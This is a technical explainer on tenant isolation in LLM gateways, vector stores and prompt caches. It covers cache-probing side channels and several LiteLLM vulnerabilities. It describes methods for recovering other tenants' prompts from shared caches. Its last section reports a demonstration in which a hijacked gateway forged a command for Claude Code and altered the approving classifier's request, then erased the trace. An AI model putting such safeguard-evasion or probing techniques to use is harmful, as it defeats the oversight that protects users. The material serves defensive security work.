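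*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes two other fixes from earlier research. Filtered-DiskANN uses the labels when adding links, and ACORN gives each embedding a longer list of neighbors so that the permitted embeddings stay connected.

A separate index for each tenant avoids the problem, and for Alder and Birch it duplicates nothing because each chunk has one owner. The only drawback is the fixed overhead. *Curator* (2024) describes a single index designed to remove that overhead too, by adapting to how each tenant's embeddings are distributed. In tests on the YFCC100M and arXiv datasets, this index was about as fast to search as separate indexes and used about as much memory as one filtered index.

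Permissions inside a company overlap much more. Alder's managers and agents can both read the manuals, but only managers can read the recall notes, so giving each role its own index would store the manuals twice. With dozens of roles, this duplication becomes significant.

*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that starts with one shared index and splits off groups of documents by role. At each step it chooses the split that saves the most search time for the storage it adds, and it stops when it reaches the operator's storage limit. It also keeps a table of which partitions each user's searches need.

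Zhong and colleagues tested HoneyBee with a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, using PostgreSQL with pgvector. They compared it with row-level security on one shared index, at an average recall of 0.95. Storage figures are multiples of the shared index's size.

| Permission structure | Storage, one partition per role | Storage, one per combination of roles | HoneyBee compared with row-level security |
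| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company hierarchy, one role per user | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× storage |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 7.0× | 134× | More than twice as fast with about 3× storage |
| Job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |
| Random permissions | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× storage |

The sixfold gain comes from the tidiest permission structure, where the average user could see only 3.6% of the documents. Users with up to nine roles could see 28.5% on average, so filtering after the search discards much less. HoneyBee therefore suits large organizations with clear departments, and operators should measure what share of documents their typical user can see before adopting a similar system. All the permissions tested were synthetic, so how well the results apply to a real company depends on how closely its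 permissions resemble the synthetic ones.

Han and colleagues report much larger gains with VEDA, a method that sorts chunks into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. At Alder, one block would hold the manuals that agents and managers share, and another would hold the recall notes. VEDA then copies blocks next to each other where storage allows, and merges them where it does not. A search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted chunks. The store then searches mixed indexes more deeply only when that could improve on the results already found.

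In tests on three datasets where each search used a single role, VEDA was 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as HoneyBee. A variant, EffVEDA, was 8.46 to 32.59 times as fast, and on a set of a million vectors it cut layout planning time from 77–1,339 seconds to 2–4 seconds. Han and colleagues also found that filtering one global index takes less computation when a user can see a large part of the data.

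These designs make permitted searches faster, but the store still has to filter by permission, because HoneyBee's partitions and VEDA's merged blocks can contain chunks that the caller isn't allowed to read. Storing copies of a chunk also complicates deletion and revocation. If Alder withdraws a recall note that the store holds in three partitions, removing it from two leaves it searchable through the third.

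### When the store's own login fails

All of this assumes the store can tell who is connecting. In November 2025, the developers of Milvus fixed a flaw that let someone without an account bypass every authentication check in its proxy, the component that receives requests. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's cybersecurity institute, an attacker could gain full administrative access to the cluster and read, change or delete data. The fix is in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5.

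Operators who could not upgrade at once could remove the `sourceID` header from requests. This implies a client could trigger the bypass by setting that header itself, much as a Birch user could with `X-Tenant` in the careless routing rule earlier.

Letting only the service that verifies tokens connect to the store would protect against this attack better than giving each customer a separate database or cluster. An outsider would have to break into that service before they could use the flaw. The same restriction would limit the ChromaDB flaws described earlier. Separate Milvus databases would not have contained the attack, because the attacker controlled the whole cluster. Separate clusters would have helped only if the attacker could not reach them all, since each would have had the same flaw.

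A database that checks logins correctly can still have flaws that leak one tenant's data to another. NVD's *CVE-2026-3172 Detail* describes a memory error in pgvector 0.6.0 through 0.8.1 that occurs when several processes build an HNSW index together. A database user could exploit it to read data from other tables or crash the server. Neither a table per tenant nor row-level security would prevent this, because the data leaks from memory, not through a query on Birch's table. The attacker needs a database login, so the risk is greatest for services that give customers direct access to the database. Alder's agents only type questions, so they would first need some way to run SQL.

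Version 0.8.2 fixes the error, but a company that rents its database may have to wait. The Build's *pgvector 0.8.2 and the trouble with parallel HNSW* warns that a fair number of hosting providers run weeks behind pgvector's releases. The helpdesk company should check the exact version its provider runs, since a provider can support pgvector without having installed the fix.

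## Can tenants leak into one another through shared caches?

A retrieval store that enforces isolation keeps Birch's chunks out of Alder's prompts, but each prompt still goes to the model provider. The provider may cache some of its work on Alder's prompt and reuse it for a later prompt from Birch. Birch receives none of Alder's text this way, but it can find out that somebody recently sent a particular text, and under favorable conditions it can work out text it did not have.

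### How prompt caching works

Before a model writes an answer, it computes intermediate numbers, called key-value states, for every token of the prompt. The states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the provider can save the states from the first prompt and load them for the second. This reuse, called prompt caching, stops at the first token that differs.

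Customers can see cache reuse in the price, speed and token counts. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write tokens to the cache and usually 0.1 times to read them back. Answers start sooner because the model doesn't have to reprocess the cached part. The response reports how many input tokens came from the cache, so customers can check their bills.

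If two customers share a cache, each of these signals can reveal one customer's activity to the other. Suppose Birch sends a long prompt for the first time and the response reports 1,408 cached tokens. Someone else must have sent a prompt with the same opening shortly before.

Providers therefore separate caches by customer. OpenAI does not share them across organizations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a finer separation on the company's own API, by workspace, a subdivision of an organization's account. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud, caches are separated by organization.

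Key pooling defeats this protection. When Alder's and Birch's requests use the same upstream credential, the provider treats them as one organization reusing its own prompts, so the two tenants can share cache entries.

### What CacheProbe found at OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a commercial gateway that sells access to many providers through one API. By default it calls them with its own credentials, but customers can supply their own provider keys. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this default lets customers share a cache.

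In each trial, one account sent 4,096 tokens of random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. Nobody else could plausibly have sent that text, so any reuse had to come from the first account. Fahey ran 250 trials for each arrangement in late 2025, with one model per provider.

| Provider | Two accounts, direct | Two accounts, OpenRouter's credentials | Two accounts, customers' own keys through OpenRouter |
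| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groq | No reuse found | Reuse in 100% of responses that reported a count | No reuse found |
| Fireworks | No reuse found | Reuse, visible in response times | No reuse found |
| OpenAI | No reuse found | Reuse in 4.8% of requests | No reuse found |

The OpenAI figure is about 12 requests in 250. That falls short of Fahey's detection rule, which required reuse in more than half of the requests. Fahey still counts it as a leak, which seems right because a chance match on thousands of random tokens is practically impossible. The rate may be low because OpenAI keeps saved states on individual machines, so a request can reuse a state only if it reaches the machine that holds it.

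Fireworks gave the clearest timing result. Answers began after 0.386 seconds on average when the prompt was in the cache and 0.428 seconds when it was not. This 42-millisecond gap is easy to detect across 250 trials but hard to detect in a single request. Timing can also be misleading. When Fahey called Groq directly from one account, responses that used the cache started later than those that did not.

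Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond to Fahey's invitation to the private repository. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains how the company keeps an account's requests on one provider to get more cache hits, and how callers can read their cached-token counts, but does not discuss whether accounts share a provider's cache. Tests in the summer of 2026 still found cache reuse between accounts.

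### The four-request test

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran those tests in *KeyPooling* to find which step on the way to the provider loses the customer's identity. Fahey's comparison could not identify that step, because switching to a customer's own key may also change the capacity, scheduling and route used for the request.

The test needs two customers and two long random prompts, made fresh for each run. With Alder and Birch as the customers, the counts of cached tokens would be:

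| Request | Sender | Prompt | Cached tokens if the cache is shared | Cached tokens if it is separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alder | *P* | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Birch | *P* | 1,408 | 0 |
| 3 | Alder | *P* | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| 4 | Birch | Unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues write the leaking pattern as [0, h, h, 0], where *h* is the number of reused tokens, and the safe one as [0, 0, h, 0]. Request 3 confirms that the provider saved the prompt. If it shows no reuse, the run is inconclusive, because a zero on request 2 might only mean that caching failed. Request 4 detects providers that report reuse for everything. One route to a Grok model reported 162 cached tokens for text that nobody had sent before, so a count above zero is not always evidence of a leak.

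### Five gateways and their defaults

The test covered five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. As shipped, they all choose an upstream credential by model, group, provider or route, not by the customer's identity, and spread requests over every credential that can serve the model.

When two customers shared one upstream credential, all five gateways leaked between them at both providers tested. The customer in Birch's position got 1,408 cached tokens through OpenAI every time, and between 1,066 and 1,074 through Anthropic, where caching has to be turned on in the request. The researchers set up the shared credential themselves, so the test doesn't measure how many operators pool credentials.

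Buying more credentials does not help if the gateway keeps choosing among them without regard to the customer, and three of the five can pick a new one for every request. Suppose the helpdesk company has three credentials in separate provider accounts, and its gateway picks one at random each time. If Alder sends the same prompt five times, the chance that Birch's single probe lands on a credential Alder has used is

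1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

and Alder's text now sits in up to three caches instead of one.

An operator can bind each customer to a credential in all five gateways, but also has to stop retries and fallbacks from using other credentials. NewAPI's retries move down through priority levels, so an operator who separates customers by priority loses the separation whenever a request fails. Sun and colleagues made a similar mistake in their first MetaAPI setup, where a broad rule about permitted models bypassed the restriction to one route. Once they had configured all five gateways correctly, they made one customer's credential fail against a simulated provider. That customer's requests failed, and none used the other customer's credential.

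### Twelve of 28 models on OpenRouter

Sun and colleagues tested OpenRouter using the 28 eligible closed models that appeared in its daily top-50 rankings between July 26 and August 1, 2026. They fixed this list before testing, so they could not choose models based on which ones leaked.

| Result | Models |
| --- | --- |
| At least one route with reuse between accounts | 12 |
| No reuse on the route tested | 1 |
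| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 leaking models carried 33.7% of the traffic to eligible models and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. The share of traffic exposed could be much smaller, because a model counts as leaking if any one of its routes leaks, and OpenRouter can send requests for one model by several routes. The team also used only one pair of accounts.

On one fixed route, cache reuse between accounts occurred in all five runs with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five with customers' own keys. This rules out a single cache shared by all of that provider's customers, because reuse would then have occurred with separate keys too.

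### What separates two customers, and what undoes it

Some providers accept a namespace, a label in the request that affects which saved prompts the request can match. At one provider, which the paper does not name, Sun and colleagues varied the account and the namespace independently, in random order:

| Provider account | Namespace | Runs with reuse between customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | 5 of 5 |
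| Same | Different | 0 of 5 |
| Different | Same | 0 of 5 |

Changing either one was enough. But OpenAI separates caches by organization, so two API keys from the same organization still share a cache.

A gateway can also apply the right label, only for a later step to remove it. Sub2API's code for Grok models derives a separate label for each customer, and the test found no leak there. Its general code for OpenAI-style requests forwards whatever label the caller supplies, and two customers who supplied the same label shared a cache. LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the label. An operator who tested only one of these paths could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

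Sun and colleagues also tested one gateway behind another, with the outer one labelling each customer. Cache reuse between customers returned when the inner gateway replaced those labels with its own, and stopped when it kept them. They ran each arrangement only once against a real provider, but five replays with a simulated provider confirmed which labels the gateways forward.

This matters if the helpdesk company buys its model access through a commercial gateway that pools credentials. Alder might then share a cache with customers of unrelated companies, even if the helpdesk company labels its own traffic carefully.

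### Confirming a known prompt

A cache hit on a known text shows that some customer on the same account sent it recently. Suppose a Birch user obtains what looks like Alder's confidential instructions for an AI agent. A hit would confirm that the document is genuine and in use. It would not identify the sender, so it might reveal little on an account with thousands of customers, but if Alder and Birch are the only two, the sender must be Alder.

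Birch has to reproduce the prompt exactly from its first token. Support agents who only type into the helpdesk application would find this very difficult, because the application writes the opening. Someone with a key that works for plain chat requests can write the whole prompt, and many prompts have public openings. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published sets of instructions for the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens, enough to meet common caching minimums before any private text begins.

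### Recovering unknown text

Extending a known opening into text the attacker has never seen is much harder. It requires several conditions at once:

- The cached-token count has to be precise enough to reveal a match one token longer. Many routes report reuse in blocks of 128 tokens, which hides most such matches.
- The attacker has to distinguish the victim's saved text from entries that the attacker's own guesses have created.
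- Requests have to keep reaching the cache that holds the victim's text, before the entry expires.
- The correct continuation has to be among the guesses.
- The attacker's rate limits and budget have to cover all the requests.

Sun and colleagues met all of these conditions on one production route, using a victim account they controlled. They recovered eight words in a row, but each was one of four words they already knew, so there were only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences (16 bits). Two attempts with eight candidate words per position failed because a request that should have hit the cache missed. They estimate that recovering eight words from a 2,048-word dictionary would take 98,370 requests with all their checks, although an attacker willing to accept more mistakes could use fewer. They found no stable production setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

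The helpdesk company should not treat these obstacles as protection, because no provider promises to keep them. Among eleven Grok models on one gateway, reported cache reuse was in single-token increments in every measurement for one model and in 128-token blocks for two others.

From GPT-5.6 onward, a prompt sent to OpenAI's models can match a saved one only at marked points, by default the ends of messages. This should make recovering a saved prompt harder, because an attacker would have to guess a whole message instead of one token at a time. Short, predictable messages would still be at risk.

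### Separate accounts, and why they run out

Giving each customer a separate account or workspace at the provider is the most dependable remedy, because the provider documents and enforces that boundary. However, an operator can't create additional OpenAI organizations itself and has to request them. Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organization, and they all share the organization's rate limits.

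A gateway with more customers than workspaces has to put some of them together. If the helpdesk company had 250 customers and spread them evenly over 100 workspaces, 50 workspaces would hold three customers and 50 would hold two. The number of pairs that share a cache would be

50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200

out of 250 × 249 ÷ 2 = 31,125 possible pairs, or 0.6%. Every customer would still share with at least one other, and a hit would now point to one or two companies instead of 249. Small groups reduce the number of possible snoopers but make each hit more revealing.

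Separation also costs money, because each customer has to fill its own cache. Suppose the helpdesk application starts every prompt with the same instructions, and 100 customers send 20 requests each while the cache entries last. At OpenAI's usual rates, and counting the normal price of sending the instructions once as 1, the instructions cost:

| Arrangement | Cache writes | Cache reads | Total |
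| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared cache | 1 × 1.25 | 1,999 × 0.1 | 201 |
| One cache per customer | 100 × 1.25 | 1,900 × 0.1 | 315 |

If each customer sent only one request, the totals would be about 11 and 125. Separation is therefore expensive only when customers send few requests. With only Alder and Birch, it adds one cache write, so the helpdesk company should use two workspaces.

Customers can also bring their own provider accounts, which Fahey recommends to OpenRouter users with sensitive prompts. They then give up OpenRouter's convenience and prices, and have to manage their own provider key.

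### A namespace derived from the verified tenant

A gateway with more customers than accounts can add a label to each request instead. Sun and colleagues propose computing it like this:

namespace = first 128 bits of HMAC(secret; tenant, model, provider, policy version)

HMAC is a hash that mixes in a secret key. The gateway reads the tenant's identity from the verified credential and keeps the key secret, so Birch cannot compute Alder's label. With 128-bit labels, two customers will practically never get the same one.

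Customers must not choose the label themselves. In tests against a simulated provider, labels chosen by honest customers prevented cache sharing in four of the five gateways; the fifth, LiteLLM, dropped them. When one customer copied another's label, sharing returned. The gateway therefore has to overwrite whatever label the client sends, as it does with the `X-Tenant` header, and keep its own label through every retry, fallback and further gateway. If it can't, it should refuse the request.

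When NewAPI derived a label and sent it to OpenAI itself, reuse between customers fell from three of three runs to none, and each customer still reused its own prompts. But a label protects customers only if the provider enforces it. When Sun and colleagues did their work, OpenAI described the relevant field, `prompt_cache_key`, as a way to influence routing, and no provider they measured offered API customers a namespace as a security boundary.

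OpenAI now suggests a separate key for each customer and says this "helps prevent cache-hit probing across customers." It also describes the feature as separate cache accounting, which may mean that it mainly separates the reported counts and charges. If so, response times might still reveal cache hits across customers. A company that relies on these keys should run the four-request test with two test customers and also compare response times, on every model and fallback route it uses.

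### Sharing only the public part

Much of the saving from caching comes from text that is the same for every customer and not secret. The gateway can let all customers share the cache for that text and start each customer's own namespace at the first private token. In the helpdesk service, the shared part would be the application's fixed instructions. Retrieved chunks, tool results and the conversation would be private, as would the instructions if they contained Alder's name.

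Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, behind five published sets of agent instructions. Compared with sharing everything, the split raised the modeled cost by 1.7 to 2.5%, and no private tokens were reusable across customers. Separating everything cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. These ratios depend on long shared instructions, so the helpdesk company would save less if its own were short.

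If the provider reports reuse in blocks of 128 tokens, the split between public and private text has to fall on a block boundary. Otherwise, one block will contain both public and private tokens. The operator also has to decide correctly what is public, and an engineer who adds a customer's name to a shared template could undo the separation without noticing.

If the provider has no field for a namespace, the gateway can write a random-looking marker into the prompt after the public part. Prompts with different markers then match only up to that point. The marker adds a median of only 17 to 24 tokens, but the model reads it as part of the prompt. On small sets of test tasks, local models that solved 100 of 100 without a marker solved 79 or 85 with one, depending on its form. A 48-request trial on a commercial model showed no harm from the marker alone.

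Hiding the cached-token count from customers is a weaker measure. If the gateway charges Alder and Birch the cached price, as in the earlier budget calculation, either customer can still detect reuse from how much of its budget a request uses. Charging everyone the full price removes that signal, but cached requests still run faster.

### When the gateway saves whole answers

A gateway can also keep its own cache of finished answers, which it returns without calling the provider. A leak from this cache is worse than one from a shared prompt cache, because another customer receives the answer itself.

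The gateway looks up a saved answer by its cache key, a fingerprint of the request. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* lists the caller's API key, the model, the endpoint, the streaming mode and a hash of the request body as the parts of its cache key, so two API keys never share answers, even within one company. Thomas (2026), in *Response Caching*, announced the feature on April 30, after Fahey's tests. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a similar cache key for its gateway, but with the provider's authentication header in place of the caller's API key.

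Neither key would separate Alder from Birch if the helpdesk company sent both customers' requests with one credential. Their separation would then depend on what the request body contains. If it contains the full prompt, including Alder's chunks, Birch can get the saved answer only by sending the same chunks. If the cache sits in front of the retrieval step and the body contains only the question, Birch's agent can receive Alder's returns policy, as in the first section.

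Cloudflare also lets the sender replace the normal cache key with a custom one, and requests with the same custom key get the same answer, whatever they ask. A programmer who used `kettle-returns` as the custom key for all customers would create the same leak. Adding the tenant's name to the key, as in `alder:kettle-returns`, would be safer, as long as the application takes the tenant from the verified identity.

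Separating cached answers by tenant is not enough when permissions differ within a company. Suppose an Alder manager asks which kettles are under review for recall, and the gateway saves an answer based on the recall notes. Agent 417, who is not allowed to read those notes, asks the same question and gets the saved answer. Because no search runs, the store never checks the agent's permissions.

A cache in front of retrieval should therefore use a key such as

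key = hash(tenant, permissions, document version, model, settings, question)

Using the user's identity instead of the permissions is safer still, but colleagues then can't share saved answers. The document version changes whenever Alder uploads or withdraws something, so a saved answer isn't reused after the note it came from is gone. The gateway should also read the user's current permissions before each lookup, because they may have changed since the last one.

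The program that builds the cache key has to mark where each field ends. If it just joins the fields, tenant `alder` with user `12` and tenant `alder1` with user `2` both produce `alder12`. Sun and colleagues avoid this in their namespace by storing each field's length alongside the field.

### When the question only has to be similar

Customers rarely ask a question in the same words, so some caches match by meaning. They compute an embedding of the question, find the closest earlier question, and return its answer if the similarity is above a threshold. A customer who asks "How long do I have to send back a broken kettle?" could then get the answer saved for an earlier question about returning faulty kettles.

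Like a search of the retrieval store, a similarity search of a shared cache can return an entry that is relevant to the query but that the tenant is not permitted to see. Raising the similarity threshold does not prevent this, because two tenants can ask the same question word for word and need different answers.

Adding the tenant's name to the text before computing the embedding is not a reliable fix either, because one different word may barely change the embedding. Like the retrieval store, the cache needs a separate index for each tenant or pre-filtering by tenant and permissions.

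A shared similarity cache also lets one customer influence another's answers. If a Birch user got the model to write a false answer to a common question about kettles, the cache could return it to Alder's agents, even though Birch never added anything to Alder's documents.

### Model servers the company runs itself

A company that runs models on its own hardware has no provider to separate its tenants' caches. It can give each tenant a dedicated deployment, at the cost described earlier, or run a shared server and separate the caches itself.

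vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a request field for this called `cache_salt`. The server mixes the value into the identifiers of its saved prompts, so prompts with different salts never match. Sun and colleagues point to it as evidence that a model server can enforce a namespace as a security boundary, which they found no commercial provider offering its API customers. SGLang, another open-source server, has a comparable feature.

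The helpdesk company's gateway would set the salt with the HMAC calculation above and discard any salt the client sends. If it left the salt empty for everyone, all tenants would share one cache. Anyone who can connect directly to the model server can choose their own salt, so only the gateway should be able to reach the server. The salt applies from the start of the prompt, so the server also computes and stores the common instructions once for each tenant.

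Three research designs, SafeKV, CachePrune and PrefixWall, try to recover some of that lost sharing by reusing harmless text across customers and keeping sensitive text apart. They depend on a classifier or a policy to decide which text is sensitive. If Alder's recall note were misclassified as harmless, it would go into the cache that Birch can probe.

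## What is exposed when the gateway itself is compromised?

Someone who takes over the gateway can read every prompt both customers send and every answer they receive, and can change them on the way through. This exposes more than a shared cache, which can reveal to Birch that somebody sent a particular prompt.

According to Obsidian Security, an intruder could take the master key, the login for the gateway's database and the key for every model provider from a LiteLLM server. If the gateway also connects agents to tools, it holds the tokens for those tools too. The prompts can also expose customer records, source code and pasted passwords.

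A gateway can store Alder's virtual key as a hash because it only has to recognize the key, but it needs the original provider key to send to the provider. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the gateway's server, and any provider keys in LiteLLM's configuration are in plain text.

### Poisoned packages in March

Most of the public evidence about gateway break-ins concerns LiteLLM, partly because it is so widely used. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, records 15 to 20 million installs of it in a typical week. Other gateways may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

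On March 24, attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 with code that stole credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables. It sent what it found to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project.

LiteLLM says the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits that count better. All versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 installs a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute for the poisoned versions alone. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal total. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs take the newest version. It is unknown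 how many of the machines that downloaded the poisoned versions held anything worth stealing.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a compromised vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two further causes. Every build step shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them. The attackers could then upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

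LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it installs fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. That would have kept out both packages, but it also delays security fixes, so an operator needs a way to let those through.

### The key check in April

Some versions of the gateway let someone without a key read its database, because they put the caller's text directly into the query that looks up a key, as the section on authentication mentions. In late March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation so far had found no way to attack the gateway without a credential. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer) gives the affected versions as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.83.0, the clean release that LiteLLM issued after the March attack.

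This flaw is CVE-2026-42208. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) The dates show how little time operators had:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 19 | LiteLLM releases the fix, version 1.83.7 |
| April 20, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its own project page |
| April 24, 16:17 | The advisory appears in GitHub's global database, which feeds automatic alerts |
| April 26, 04:24 | First attack that Sysdig observed |

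Most headlines reported the last gap, which was 36 hours. An operator who followed the project's own page had more than five days, and an attacker who read the code changes had a week.

The attacker went straight to the three tables that held virtual keys, provider credentials, and the gateway's stored environment variables. When a lowercase table name returned nothing, the attacker retried with LiteLLM's capitalization, so they had probably read its database schema beforehand. Sysdig saw no one use stolen keys afterward, so the incident is good evidence of the attacker's intent and speed, but not of a theft.

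Of the three tables, the one holding environment variables would be the most useful to a thief. It typically includes the master key in readable form, which would give an outsider administrator access. The virtual keys are useless if the gateway stored only hashes, and the thief would need a second key to decrypt the provider credentials.

Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported on May 11 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added this flaw to its catalog of flaws that attackers have used. Federal agencies must fix each flaw in the catalog by a deadline.

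### A test feature that ran commands

CVE-2026-42271 is a command injection flaw in LiteLLM, meaning that the software ran text from a request as an operating-system command. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving it. The test accepted a complete server configuration, including the command that starts the server, so any user with a valid key could run programs on the gateway's machine (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw goes back to version 1.74.2, and version 1.83.7 fixed it. CISA listed the flaw on June 8 and set a deadline of June 22 (GCVE, 2026).

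A second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could let a request past the login check without a valid key in some configurations. Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, did not properly validate the Host header, the line in a request that names the site it is for. An outsider with no account could combine the two flaws to run programs on the gateway.

Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using this pair. The link is plausible but unconfirmed, since CISA's entry still listed ransomware use of the command flaw as unknown in the copy that GCVE updated on November 4.

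### A restriction that became a permission

Obsidian Security published three LiteLLM flaws on June 11. The attack started from an ordinary user, who can call models and create virtual keys for themselves. An organization administrator manages one group of users, and a proxy administrator controls the whole gateway.

Each virtual key can also have a list of permitted routes (the addresses of the gateway's functions), which is meant to limit what the key can do. If Alder has a program that only asks questions, its key can list only the chat route, and a thief who steals that key can't do much more than chat.

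LiteLLM checked every request twice. In outline, the code did this:

```
WRONG
check 1: pass if the owner's role permits the route,
         or if the key's list contains it
check 2: pass if the key's list is empty or contains the route
```

The second half of check 1 is the mistake. Without it, the list could only take permissions away:

```
RIGHT
check 1: pass if the owner's role permits the route
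check 2: pass if the key's list is empty or contains the route
```

The two versions differ in only one of six cases:

| Does the role permit the route? | The key's list | Correct result | LiteLLM's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Empty | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Contains the route | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Omits the route | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Empty | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Contains the route | Refuse | **Allow** |
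| No | Omits the route | Refuse | Refuse |

A tester checking whether the list restricts a key would try the third case and see it work. The fifth case looks pointless, because nobody would sensibly list a route that the key's owner isn't allowed to use.

It was dangerous partly because ordinary users could write the lists too. When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked only that the key belonged to that user, then saved whatever list the user supplied. A user could therefore create a key that reached administrator functions.

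The function behind the route made the last permission check. The function for editing a user's record checked that users were editing their own record but not which fields they changed, so users could change their own role. An ordinary user who reached this function through the first flaw could become a proxy administrator. An organization administrator could do the same without the first flaw, because their role already permitted that route.

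The third flaw was in custom filters, Python code that an administrator can upload for the gateway to run on requests. LiteLLM tried to confine this code, but it could still break out and run programs on the server. Until a patch in late February, the functions that accepted the code also failed to check that the user was an administrator, so an ordinary user could go directly from a self-made key to control of the machine. The patch added that check, so an attacker then had to become an administrator first, but the faulty route check remained for another two months.

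Each layer of the code relied on an earlier one to check the caller's permissions. Obsidian Security recommends that every function confirm that the caller is allowed to perform the specific action, even if the route check has already let them in.

Alder's support agents could not have used these flaws by typing questions, because they have no account on the gateway. Alder's administrator might have been able to, if the helpdesk company let customers manage their virtual keys on the gateway. A dishonest administrator could then have taken control of Birch's keys, budgets and traffic.

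Obsidian Security reported the flaws on February 19. LiteLLM needed several patches because other functions wrote to the same field without checks, and it completed the fixes on April 25 in version 1.83.14. Two of the three flaws had no CVE number until at least May 20, so an operator relying on CVE alerts would have missed those two for almost a month after the fix.

One route to the server remains by design. A LiteLLM administrator can register MCP servers that the gateway starts as local programs. Obsidian Security used this to get control of a machine running version 1.88.0, despite a list of permitted commands. Obsidian calls this a trade-off, not a bug. Anyone who gives out a LiteLLM administrator account should assume that it comes with control of the server.

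### September, October and the question of upgrades

CVE-2026-59822 is the flaw Shriki found in LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, where a failed key check produced an empty identity with no restrictions. NVD (2026) published its record on July 8. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that on September 2 CISA added the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws to its list of exploited flaws and gave agencies until September 16 to fix both.

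On October 13, the security company Check Point described two more flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) let any account holder change the gateway's running configuration, which could lead to control of the server. The other flaw (CVE-2026-59823) let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so collect provider keys.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes a 2024 flaw that let a caller redirect the LiteLLM gateway to a server of their choice, which then received the provider key. The fix blocked the field that names the server only at the top level of a request, not when it was nested. Attackers have since tried to steal keys through LiteLLM's connection-test feature.

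| Made public | Class of error | First safe version | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 24 | Poisoned packages | 1.83.0 | 119,000 downloads |
| April 20 | SQL injection in the key check | 1.83.7 | Attacks seen, CISA listing |
| By June 8 | Command injection in a test feature | 1.83.7 | Attacks seen, CISA listing |
| June 11 | Unchecked permissions and unsafe custom code | 1.83.14 | Demonstration by researchers |
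| By July 8 | Failed key check treated as a pass | 1.84.0 | Attacks seen, CISA listing |
| October 13 | Missing permission check, redirected requests | 1.83.9 | Report by researchers |

An operator who upgraded to 1.83.7 in April and no further would still have been exposed to the vulnerabilities in the last three rows. Version 1.84.0 has every fix in the table and was apparently out by June, since Obsidian Security had tested 1.88.0 by then. The September listing and the October report mattered mainly to operators who were months behind on upgrades. Upgrading would not have stopped the October attack that used an unrevoked master key, because the attacker logged in normally.

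### Changing the answers

The client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the client can verify that it is talking to the gateway but not that the gateway is passing on the model's output unchanged.

In a demonstration by Obsidian Security, a developer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, through a LiteLLM gateway that the researchers had taken over. Claude Code can run commands on the developer's computer. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a request to run a command.

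Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier approves each action instead of the developer. The request to the classifier also went through the gateway, so the researchers altered it to make the action look permitted. The command ran and gave them control of the developer's computer. The gateway then removed the forged step from later requests to the model, so they contained no record of what had happened.

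Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and models often refuse. An intruder in the gateway can rewrite traffic regardless of what the model would refuse, and also controls any filters that run there. Researchers did this in LiteLLM with callbacks, the standard way for operators to run their own code on every request. A callback set in the configuration file does not appear on the administrator's screen.

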